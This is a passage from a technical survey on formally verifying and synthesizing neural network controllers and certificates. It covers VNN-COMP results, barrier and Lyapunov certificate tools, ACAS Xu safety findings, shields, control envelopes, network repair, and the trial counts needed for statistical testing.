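| Image generators | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Wear of machine parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min | 62 of 62 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

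These shares depend heavily on which problems the organizers include. The creators of the photograph set left out images that a single quick bound could settle, so 80% understates what the tool can do on those networks. Another set has 60 problems from classifiers with certified training, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. It settled 38 of the 60 in the competition. The sets also change every year, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets in the main track, compared with 24 in 2026.

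Developers also tune their tools to the competition's problem sets. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, the three tools that use graphics processors together settled 2,308 of 2,500 problems, but all three settled the same problem in only 948 cases. On small colour photographs, they together settled 2,364 of 2,500, but 2,262 of those results were refutations and only 102 were proofs, so a high share of settled problems can mean that most of the networks are not robust.

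### Why parameter counts mislead

A robustness proof covers only a tiny box around one image, while a control certificate has to hold over the whole state region. The competition's simplest entry, SuperSimple, shows how much this difference matters. It searches for violations by gradient, then tries bound propagation without splitting the problem.

SuperSimple settled 46% of the main track. On one set of image classifiers with 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, it found 21 proofs, while the best tools found 25. It proved none of the six valid control certificates in the Cersyve set, though each has at most about 4,000 parameters. So verifying a certificate can require case splits that verifying a network hundreds of times its size does not.

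The two tasks are closer when compared by number of state variables, which is a fairer measure. The largest plant with a synthesized neural controller is still the neural model of a full quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and took Dai and colleagues 65.7 hours. Shi and colleagues reached eight state variables with very small networks, and Badings and colleagues reached about four with 384 hidden neurons. Closed-loop verifiers do not handle much larger plants, since CLIPPER's largest aircraft model also has 12 state variables, even though its proof covers only a limited time.

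### Fixed and learned controllers in the same tool

*A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) uses one counterexample loop for both verifying and synthesizing controllers. Its tool, Fossil 2.0, trains a certificate by gradient descent and checks it with an SMT solver. If there is no controller yet, the tool trains one alongside the certificate.

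Two of their benchmarks are identical except for the controller. The plant has two state variables, and the closed loop must reach a goal region and stay there without entering an unsafe one. In one benchmark the controller is a precomputed LQR, and in the other the tool has to learn a linear controller. The averages over ten runs are:

| Controller | Successful runs | Training | Checking | Total |
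|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0.19 s | 4.26 s | 4.45 s |
| Learned | 10 | 0.28 s | 0.95 s | 1.23 s |

Training took about 50% longer when the tool also learned the controller, but the whole run took less than a third as long as verifying a given controller. The solver finished sooner, possibly because the tool could choose a controller that suited its certificate. Synthesis was as reliable as verification here, although it is harder in theory.

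The other benchmarks are weaker evidence because they use different plants for the two tasks. The average success rate was 92% on the 13 benchmarks that required only a certificate, and 96% on the 12 that also required a controller. But the plants with learned controllers had at most three state variables, compared with up to eight for the plants without one, and all but one of the controllers were linear.

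To learn a controller, Edwards and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that rewards motion toward the target. When they removed it on six benchmarks, the success rate fell from 97% to 80% and the average time rose from 7.1 to 10.6 seconds. The results show that the gap can vanish for a small linear controller, but they don't cover policies with thousands of weights.

### Training, failed checks and the final check

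The time for a synthesis run consists of training, failed checks and the final, successful check. Someone who already has a valid certificate needs to run only the final check. Papers that report only the total therefore omit the number that matters most for comparing synthesis with verification.

Fossil 2.0 spends about 72% of its time on solver checks, based on the summed average times for the 25 benchmarks. Edwards and colleagues expect this to limit the method, because gradient descent scales well to more dimensions and SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic generally do not. Other methods can also spend most of their time on the final check. Counterexample training did so on the planar quadrotor, but the later CT-BaB spent more time on training than on the check.

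*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Cersyve-9, a benchmark of nine control tasks. Each task has a fixed policy, so the results measure the search for a certificate, not the joint search for a certificate and a policy. The certificate, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, estimates how close the system will ever come to breaking its safety constraint. Other ReLU networks replace any nonlinear equations for the plant or the constraint, so a MILP solver can check the certificate.

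After initial training, the program fine-tunes the certificate in a counterexample loop that calls the solver only when gradient search finds no more violations. In the table, fine-tuning includes the failed checks, and the sixth column divides fine-tuning plus the final check by the final check alone:

| Task | State variables | Fine-tuning | Checks | Final check | Ratio | Safe states certified |
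|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 58 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 12 s | 16 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 133 | 75% |
| Simplified quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 20 | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 172 s | 1.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48 s | 8 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 312 s | 2 | 87% |
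| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 156 | 40% |

The median ratio is 16. Including the initial training, which takes another 100,000 steps, would raise it. On five tasks the first check succeeded, so all the extra time went into fine-tuning and gradient search. Only the robot arm task needed many checks. The ratio doesn't rise steadily with the number of state variables, and nine tasks are too few to estimate how it grows.

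Much of the fine-tuning time depends on how well the program searches for violations. Violations tend to lie near the edge of the certified region, where an ordinary gradient search gets stuck, so Yang and colleagues turn the search direction to run along the edge. Fine-tuning on the cart-pole took 83 seconds with this change and 77 minutes with the ordinary search. On the robot arm, fine-tuning with the ordinary search did not finish within 100,000 steps.

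The time a check takes depends just as strongly on training. During the initial training, Yang and colleagues penalize networks in which neighbouring states activate different neurons, which leaves fewer linear pieces for the solver to examine. Without the penalty, the unicycle's final check took 43 minutes instead of 12 seconds, and three other tasks exceeded a two-hour limit. The short check times in the table therefore come from networks that training had made easy to check. An arbitrary network of the same size could take far longer to check, so the ratios probably overstate how much longer synthesis takes than checking an arbitrary certificate.

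The last column of the table also matters because fine-tuning can remove violations by shrinking the certified region. Yang and colleagues counter this by rewarding certificates that include more states from which the system enters the region in one step. Without this reward, the search still technically succeeded, but its result was useless because the certified share fell to 1.4% on the cart-pole and to zero on the robot arm.

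### When the check is fast and training still fails

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) study barrier functions in *SEEV*. A trajectory can leave the certified region only through its boundary, so their verifier examines only the linear pieces of the network that touch the boundary. It starts from one such piece, switches one neuron at a time to reach neighbouring pieces, and uses a linear program to test whether each neighbour also touches the boundary. It then tries simple sufficient conditions on each piece before solving a harder nonlinear problem.

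| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | SEEV | Earlier exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux system | 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 21 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60 s | 299 s |
| Eighth-order system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22 s | over 3 hours |

The network with 1,024 neurons was the quickest to check because its boundary crosses only 15 pieces. The largest plant, an eighth-order linear system, has no control input, so it requires finding a certificate but not a controller. The obstacle avoidance and spacecraft examples do have a control input, but a small optimization problem picks each action, so there is no separate policy network to synthesize.

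Zhang and colleagues also tested how often training produces a valid certificate. They used two of the plants and four network sizes for each, with three runs per size and at most 50 passes through the training data. Twelve of the 24 runs succeeded when training used counterexamples from the verifier, and only one did without them. For the eighth-order system, checking a network with four layers of 16 neurons takes 22 seconds, yet one of the three runs at that size failed even with counterexamples. All three failed with four layers of eight neurons. Faster verification leaves time for more attempts but does not directly fix these training failures.

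In other cases, verification prevents the search from finishing. For the spacecraft, verifying a network with two layers of 16 neurons timed out under ordinary training, so Zhang and colleagues could not train one with a complete proof. They then penalized differences between the activation patterns along the boundary. With a weak penalty the boundary had about 204,000 pieces, but a strong one cut this to about 14,000. On a deeper network for the same spacecraft, the strong penalty cut the number of pieces to check from 6,371 to 627 without reducing how much of the safe region was certified.

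### ACAS Xu: design first, verify later

By contrast, researchers trained the 45 prototype networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu without a verifier or a certificate. The system's designers had first computed a table of advisories by dynamic programming, which works backward from the possible outcomes of an encounter to find the best advisory in each state on a grid. The table took up about two gigabytes, so the researchers trained the networks, which take up about three megabytes, to imitate it.

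The standard benchmark has ten properties and 186 combinations of property and network. In the original experiments, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186, taking at most 116 seconds per combination, with 139 proved and 47 refuted. Even SuperSimple settled 92. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, but the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) tested whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the states into small cells and worked backward from collisions to find the encounters that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters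 in which the original networks let the aircraft collide. The 139 proofs remain correct, but together they do not prove that the system prevents collisions.

Repairing the networks would mean searching for new weights that allow a closed-loop proof. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues had already proposed a hybrid design that avoids this search. It uses the networks where analysis shows that they agree with the table, and falls back on a retained part of the table elsewhere. The design needs more memory than the networks alone and can be no safer than the table.

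## When is it easier to build a safe controller than to check an arbitrary one?

Damour and colleagues' hybrid design is one of several ways to avoid searching for safe weights, each of which involves a tradeoff. Designers can use these methods because they can choose what has to be proved, whereas a verifier must check the network it is given.

### A change of variables for linear systems

The hardness of static output feedback disappears when the controller measures the whole state, thanks to a change of variables. Let the state change at the rate Ax + Bu, with u = Kx and V(x) = xᵀPx for a positive definite matrix P. Then V falls along every trajectory exactly when

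P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP ≺ 0

where "≺ 0" means that the matrix is negative definite. The term PBK multiplies two unknowns, so the condition is not convex in P and K. Multiplying on both sides by Q = P⁻¹ gives

(A + BK)Q + Q(A + BK)ᵀ ≺ 0

The unknowns K and Q now appear together only in the product KQ. Calling this product Y gives

AQ + BY + (AQ + BY)ᵀ ≺ 0

This condition is linear in Q and Y, so a semidefinite program can find both at once, which gives the controller K = YQ⁻¹. Every stabilizing K corresponds to some Q and Y, so no solutions are lost. In the running example with V(x) = px², setting q = 1/p and y = wq turns the decrease condition into 0.2q < y < 2.2q.

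The substitution Y = KQ easily breaks down when the problem changes. If the controller receives only the measurements Cx, then Y = KCQ, and most solutions Y do not correspond to any K. Limits on the entries of K are also hard to impose, because K = YQ⁻¹ is not linear in Y and Q. The substitution does not apply to a ReLU policy, because such a policy is not a matrix.

Another way to make output feedback design tractable is to give the controller memory, since the NP-hardness comes from requiring a controller without it. The controller can then estimate the state from past measurements and apply a gain to the estimate. Engineers can design such a controller in polynomial time whenever one exists.

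### Networks that are stable for every setting of the weights

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure to train neural controllers. The method starts with a base controller that already stabilizes the plant and an observer that predicts the next measurement. A neural network receives the prediction error, or "surprise", and adds a correction to the base controller's action.

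The running example shows why this is stable. Add a disturbance d to the plant and a correction n from the network to the base action −0.5x:

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + d_t = 0.7x_t + n_t + d_t

The observer predicts 1.2x_t + u_t, so the surprise is exactly d_t. The surprise does not depend on the network's earlier corrections, so no feedback loop can amplify those corrections. Once the disturbances stop, the corrections fade if the network itself is stable, and the state shrinks by 30% per step.

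Barbara and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks, a type of network with memory that is stable for every choice of parameters. They can therefore train with ordinary unconstrained gradient descent, and every controller produced during training is stable.

But a stable system can still be unsafe. Suppose the network multiplies each surprise by −50. A single disturbance of 0.1 moves the state from 0 to 0.1, and the correction then moves it to −4.93, far outside [−1, 1], before the state decays.

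The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the true plant has 1.3 in place of 1.2, the surprise includes 0.1x, which restores the feedback loop. The same network then produces oscillations that grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step. The loop would still be stable here if the correction changed less than twice as fast as the surprise, so limiting the network's steepness gives some protection. Barbara and colleagues also use such limits to control how strongly the closed loop responds to disturbances.

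*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, 2024) recounts a 1976 result that, for linear plants, this structure includes every stabilizing linear controller. For nonlinear plants, Barbara and colleagues prove similar coverage only for certain classes. When the dynamics are nonlinear, the measurements partial and the disturbances unknown, two trajectories may no longer converge, though the effect of the disturbances stays bounded.

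Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build in only a limit on the certificate's steepness. One way is to divide each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Any choice of weights then satisfies the limit, but not necessarily the Lyapunov condition, so the controller and certificate must still be trained and then verified by branch and bound. The limit also bounds the certificate's second and third derivatives, which tightens the bounds that branch and bound computes on each box.

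The limit restricts the certificate little, because a Lyapunov function stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant. It can restrict the controller more, and in the running example a limit below 0.2 would exclude every safe weight.

### A verified backup next to the network

A shield is a small program that replaces the network's action when that action could be unsafe. It needs a backup controller and a set of states that the backup never leaves. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup acts.

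In the running example, the backup can be u = −0.5x and the set can be [−1, 1]. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.8. The next state would be 1.46, which is outside the set, so the shield applies −0.4 instead and the state moves to 0.56. This works for any network, because the proof involves only the backup.

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) build a backup controller from the neural network it protects. A random search finds a linear rule that imitates the network in simulation, with a large penalty for unsafe states. A convex solver then looks for a polynomial barrier function for that rule. If the solver finds none, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states and adds rules until they cover every starting state, which took three linear rules for one pendulum.

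They tested 15 plants, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps on each. In the table, settling time is the average number of steps before the system reaches a steady state:

| Plant | State variables | Failures without shield | Shield interventions | Time to build shield | Settling time, network with shield | Settling time, backup only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 18 min | 44 | 59 |
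| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 3 min | 146 | 514 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 17 min | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 20 min | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 10 min | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure. The platoon's network has 1,200 hidden neurons, far more than the synthesized controllers with complete proofs, but its size does not affect the proof. The backup alone would also be safe but slower, in some cases by a factor of more than two. On the oscillator, 26% of the interventions were unnecessary. The proofs cover discrete-time polynomial approximations of the plants, so applying them to a real plant requires an allowance for the difference.

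The network also made the backup easier to find. For a pendulum with a weak motor, Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear rule directly, but they quickly found one by imitating a neural network. When the task changes, replacing only the shield may be enough. After they lengthened the pole in the cart-pole task by 15 cm, building a new shield took four minutes, while training a network of the size they used takes at least 25 minutes.

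*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) uses the shield during training as well. It generates a family of LQR controllers and searches for a schedule that switches among them every 100 steps and keeps every reachable state safe. Matrix products are enough to compute the reachable states when the plant and controllers are linear.

Ordinary reinforcement learning violated the safety limits on every benchmark, up to 3.6 million times, while shielded training never did. The shielded networks earned higher rewards on 19 of the 23 benchmarks in the published comparison and 24 to 40% lower rewards on the other four.

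The largest verified plant has 896 state variables, and verification took about 50 minutes on average. The plant is a stack of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, so its size probably overstates the difficulty. The largest plant for which a network was trained has 224 variables. All the plants are linear, and the proofs cover at most 1,000 steps.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

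A shield has to run for as long as the network does. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that does the check before deployment instead. It starts from a control envelope, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state instead of a single action.

Take a robot at distance p from a wall that chooses a speed v toward it for the next T seconds. The envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. Each allowed action leaves the robot on the right side of the wall, so any sequence of allowed actions is safe forever. If a network f chooses the speed, it remains to prove that

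for every p ≥ 0: f(p) ≥ 0 and p − T·f(p) ≥ 0

This question is about applying the network once, and answering it requires no search for a certificate because the envelope's proof already supplies one. For real plants, Teuber and colleagues prove the envelope safe in a theorem prover that handles differential equations, so the guarantee covers continuous time. Their cruise-control envelope always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only when enough distance remains.

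The resulting conditions usually contain polynomials, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues replace each polynomial with linear bounds and pass the linear queries to an ordinary verifier. They then check apparent counterexamples exactly, which is manageable because the network is linear around each one. For a collision-avoidance system, simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion queries, while their method needed 19,000.

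That system is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Other researchers had already proved an envelope for it. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of its networks, each with 270 ReLUs, against an intruder in level flight. They proved two safe, excluding "clear of conflict" advisories, in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and within six hours the tool listed between 5,000 and 49,000 regions of counterexamples for each. In one counterexample, a network switched its advice from a climb to a steep descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

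A network that fails such a check may still be safe, because the envelope may not cover every safe behavior. The method also requires someone to find and prove a good envelope. This is itself a synthesis problem, but researchers need to solve it only once per plant and can reuse the envelope for every later network.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic and perfect sensors and brakes. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that even tiny errors make some envelopes unsafe. The robot may come to rest at p = 0, where the slightest error in its speed pushes it into the wall. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors add up over many steps, so the robot has to be able to back away.

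The cruise-control envelope had a similar flaw. It let the car get so close that only full braking would avoid a crash, and slightly weaker braking would cause one. Teuber and colleagues therefore first check that, for every state, the envelope allows some action that stays safe despite any error within a stated limit. They then check that the network always chooses such an action.

Including rounding errors increased the verification time for a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs from two minutes to nine. The time rose from 19 to 27 minutes for one of the two safe collision-avoidance networks and from 16 to 19 minutes for the other. Another tool then took less than about two hours per network to generate chip code that keeps rounding errors within the limit, so the guarantee covers the rounded network that runs on the chip.

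### Repairing one layer

A designer with a nearly safe network can edit its weights to repair it. Wurm notes that the edit must be small enough that the rest of the safety argument still holds. General repair has the same ∃∀ form as synthesis, but changing a single layer can be much easier.

If only the output layer changes, the same ReLUs stay active at any given input, so the output there is linear in the new weights. In earlier layers, a weight affects both a neuron's value and whether the neuron is active. For example, at x = 1, the output of y = ReLU(wx − 1) falls from 1 to 0 as w falls from 2 to 1, then stays at 0 as w falls further, so the output is not linear in w.

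*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these two effects by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy decides which neurons are active, and the edited copy computes their values. In the example, the neuron stays active for every x above 0.5 whatever the new w is, and its value there is wx − 1. A linear program can find the smallest edit to one layer that corrects a list of inputs, or prove that no edit to that layer corrects them all.

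The method can also correct infinitely many inputs. The edit doesn't move the network's linear regions, so a linear condition holds throughout a region if it holds at the region's corners. The "for all x" condition therefore becomes a finite list of linear constraints on the edit.

The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. Changing w to 3 in the example makes the output jump from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that for ordinary networks, even single-layer repair is NP-hard. The number of regions also limits the method. They compute the regions for lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space, which cover far less than the full operating region of a six-variable drone.

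Small edits can also cause new errors. In an example from *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects one input but causes an error on another. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites an argument that changing only the output layer often comes too late to correct a fault. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents a method that edits several layers by repeatedly calling a verifier, so its speed depends on the verifier's.

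In a closed loop, correcting the action at one state also changes which states come next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) accounts for this by deriving new constraints whenever reachability analysis fails. The repair always terminates, and an exhaustive variant finds a repair if one exists within the tool's approximation of the plant. Repair takes a lot of computation over long time horizons, and an initially unsafe controller may need many patches.

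Another option is to leave the controller alone and repair its certificate. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) does this when a new unsafe area, such as an obstacle, appears. It uses a linear program to adjust only the last layer of the existing barrier function. The barrier conditions are linear in that layer's parameters because the policy and the earlier layers are fixed. The program checks these conditions at grid points, with a safety margin to cover the states in between.

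### Checking each input as it arrives

Finding robust parameters for a classifier is Σ2P-complete in Marro and Lombardi's setting, but a check at run time avoids that search. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every incoming input x. If the attack finds a point within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class, Counter-Attack flags x instead of answering, and a person or a slower model can take over.

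Suppose an attacker changes the classifier's answer by moving an input x to x′, at most ε away. Then x is within ε of x′ and the classifier assigns it a different class, so Counter-Attack flags x′. No attack of that size can produce a wrong answer without a flag, whatever the network's weights are.

An attacker with a radius larger than ε must find an x′ in the wrong class such that every input within ε of x′ is also in that class. This problem has the form ∃∀, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ2P-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so the attacker has the harder problem in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi caution that the attack is probably easy in practice if the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

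The defender needs more computation to get this advantage. If a classifier runs in polynomial time, attacking it is at most an NP problem, because a successful attack is quick to check. Attacking such a classifier therefore can't be Σ2P-hard unless NP = Σ2P. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with an exact solver used roughly one core-hour per image and network, even though the networks were small. A bounding method used instead of the exact solver would still flag every non-robust input, but it would also flag some robust ones.

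The number of flags depends on the network. If a network is robust nowhere, all its inputs would be flagged, and an attacker can still cause flags on purpose. For a drone in flight, a flag is useful only if a safe backup can take over, so the drone still needs a shield.

### The price of an easier proof

Restricted architectures and single-layer repairs may exclude the weights that perform best. Shields, envelopes and stable-by-design controllers need a model of the plant, and their guarantees are only as reliable as that model. Counter-Attack needs no plant model, but it must solve a hard problem for every input.

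A shield's safe set also has a price. If it is too small, the shield overrides harmless actions, while a larger one usually takes a more complicated formula to describe. Zhu and colleagues measured this by changing the degree of the polynomial that defines the set, in tests with far more interventions than before:

| Plant | Degree | Time to verify | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
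| Pendulum | 2 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 23 s | 40,542 | 8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 24 s | 30,787 | 9% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 7% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25 s | 123,671 | 27% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 173 s | 43,952 | 8% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 540 s | 37,990 | 9% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | over 2 hours | – | – |

Using a higher degree removed a quarter of the interventions for the pendulum and added little overhead. For the self-driving car, it removed only 4% of them and nearly quadrupled the overhead.

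A safety filter does not have to reduce performance. Oh (2025) proves in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that if the filter overrides very little beyond what safety requires, the best policy trained with it achieves as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. In tests on simulated robots, filtered training caused no violations and matched or exceeded the rewards of unfiltered training. But the safe states missing from the Cersyve certificates suggest that such a permissive filter is hard to find and prove.

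## Does the gap remain when proof is replaced by testing?

An engineer who cannot prove a controller safe can still test it on random trials, such as simulated drone flights from random starting states, where a crash counts as a failure. Testing weakens the claim from "safe at every state" to "fails on at most a small share of trials", but it removes most of the gap between verification and synthesis, because engineers can train a controller by any method and test the result on fresh trials. The gap returns if they use the same trials both to choose the controller and to show that it rarely fails.

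### A controller fixed before the test

Suppose a controller's true failure rate is above ε. It then passes N independent trials in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^N. Keeping this chance of a lucky pass below β requires

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, that requires 1,375 trials without a failure. The calculation does not depend on the network, so the number is the same for ten neurons and ten billion.

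The test can also tolerate some failures. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, show that with up to m failures it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/ε)·(m + ln(1/β) + √(2m·ln(1/β)))

For ten failures, this gives 4,044 trials. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) uses a similar scheme for a neural controller that flies a towing kite and ignores a set number of the worst simulations.

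### Choosing the controller with the same trials

A search over many candidates tends to pick ones that pass their tests by luck. If there are M candidates, the chance that any bad one passes all N trials is at most M·(1 − ε)^N, so the required number of trials grows with the logarithm of M. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes 2,062 trials, compared with 1,375 for a single candidate.

The bound also applies to neural networks, because a computer stores each weight in finitely many bits. Each bit doubles the number of candidates and adds about 69 trials, so 1,000 weights of 32 bits need 2.2 million trials, about 1,600 times as many as a fixed controller. This gap grows only in proportion to the number of bits, whereas brute-force search grows exponentially. The bound doesn't cover the work of finding weights that pass all 2.2 million trials, which is a fitting problem and can be NP-hard.

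Convex problems need fewer trials. In the scenario approach, the designer draws N random situations and finds the best design that meets the requirements in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the bound

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of unknowns. In their first example, the unknowns are two controller gains and a limit on the output's variance, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is 5,206 samples. With d = 1,000 and β = one in a million, it is about 203,000.

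A sharper formula by Alamo and colleagues reduces the required number of samples to about 118,000. That number can't fall much further, because the average failure rate on the hardest convex problems is d/(N + 1). Getting even the average down to 1% takes about 100,000 samples.

The bound depends on convexity because at most d of the samples determine the solution of a convex problem. Deleting any of the others would not change the design, so they act as a test set. A neural controller has no such limit, since every sample may influence the weights. *The scenario approach* by Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) describes later extensions of the theory to nonconvex problems, but the formula above does not apply to them.

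### What uniform convergence gives for neural networks

Uniform-convergence bounds do not need convexity. They hold for all possible weights at once, so they also hold for whichever weights training finds. The number of trials depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, ξ. This is the size of the largest set of trials on which the weights can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019) quotes the bound

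N ≥ (4/ε)·(ξ·ln(12/ε) + ln(2/β))

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove that ξ is at most proportional to W·L·log W for ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, where W is the number of weights and L is the number of layers. Some networks come close to that limit. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons and one output has 1,051 weights. For this network, their explicit formula limits ξ to at most about 28,400. With that value, the earlier bound on the number of trials gives about 81 million.

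Even that figure assumes that the sign of a single network output determines whether a trial passes. In a closed-loop run the controller acts many times, which can raise the VC dimension further. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) notes that the dimension of a design problem may be hard to estimate or even infinite.

| How the controller was chosen | Trials for ε = 0.01, β = one in a million |
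|---|---|
| Fixed before the test | 1,375 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 2,062 |
| Convex design, 1,000 unknowns | 118,000 to 203,000 |
| 1,000 weights of 32 bits, by counting | 2.2 million |
| 1,051 real-valued weights, by VC dimension | 81 million |

For this network, counting the possible weights gives a much better bound than the VC dimension. Both bounds are pessimistic because they allow for weights that no sensible training run would produce.

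### Bounds that depend on how much training used

The method in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rough controller and a pool of recorded trials. It adds the trial with the worst failure to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the controller passes every trial outside the training set. This is the counterexample loop with a finite pool in place of a verifier, and it avoids counting weights.

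The guarantee depends on how many trials the loop picked. By the formula, a controller for which the loop picked 100 trials requires a pool of about 17,000 for the same ε and β, however many weights it has. But nobody knows in advance how many trials the loop will pick, and if it uses the whole pool, there is no guarantee.

The method has been applied to a neural policy that steers two robots through a narrow opening. For a simpler controller with two parameters and 128 trials, the bound on the failure rate averaged 29%, while the true rate was 16%. PAC-Bayes, a rival approach that penalizes designs for differing from a guess made before seeing the data, gave a bound of 35%. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses a similar idea to learn neural certificates from recorded trajectories, but leaves designing the controller at the same time to later work.

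### Testing after training

A designer who can generate new trials does not need these larger numbers. The controller is fixed once training ends, so 1,375 fresh trials are enough.

The controller may of course fail, and then the designer has to revise it and test again. Each new attempt is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck, so later tests have to be longer. One of the schedules that Alamo and colleagues discuss sets the length of the k-th test at

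(1/ε)·ln(π²k²/(6β))

This keeps the chance of ever accepting a bad controller below β, over any number of attempts. A full test takes 1,432 trials on the first attempt, 1,892 on the tenth and 2,813 on the thousandth. Rejecting a bad controller usually takes far fewer, because the test can stop at the first failure. A controller that fails on 10% of trials is rejected after ten trials on average.

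A test that allows no failures can reject acceptable controllers when no perfect controller exists. Alamo and colleagues give an example where failure rates up to 10% are acceptable and the best design fails on about 7.4% of trials. By their formula, such a test has at least a 98% chance of rejecting each of the first million candidates, even if all of them are the best design. Allowing more failures in later, longer tests solves this.

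### What the trials have to satisfy

The trials must come from the conditions in which the controller will operate. A car controller that always fails in fog could pass 1,375 test drives in clear summer weather and then fail in November fog. Similarly, a bound obtained from trials in a simulator covers the simulated plant, not the real one.

The test must also have no influence on training. If engineers add the failed test cases to the training data and rerun the same test, the controller may have learned only those cases, so a perfect score no longer supports the bound. The same happens when a large model's training data contain questions from its release test.

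Selecting among many controllers can also contaminate a test, though less directly. A controller with a 2% failure rate passes 300 trials in a row about once in 430 attempts. If a team tries 1,000 such controllers whose failures are unrelated, it has a 90% chance of finding one that passes. Reporting only that test would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the controller's failure rate is below 1%, when it is actually 2%. A thousand candidates fixed in advance can share one test if it is long enough, as in the table. Candidates revised in response to the results need fresh trials each time, which is why Alamo and colleagues rule out reusing samples in their scheme.

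The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to rule out. At β = one in a million, the number of trials is about 13.8/ε. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one flight in a billion would take 13.8 billion failure-free flights, or about 26,000 years of flying at one minute per flight.

### Almost every state is not enough for a certificate

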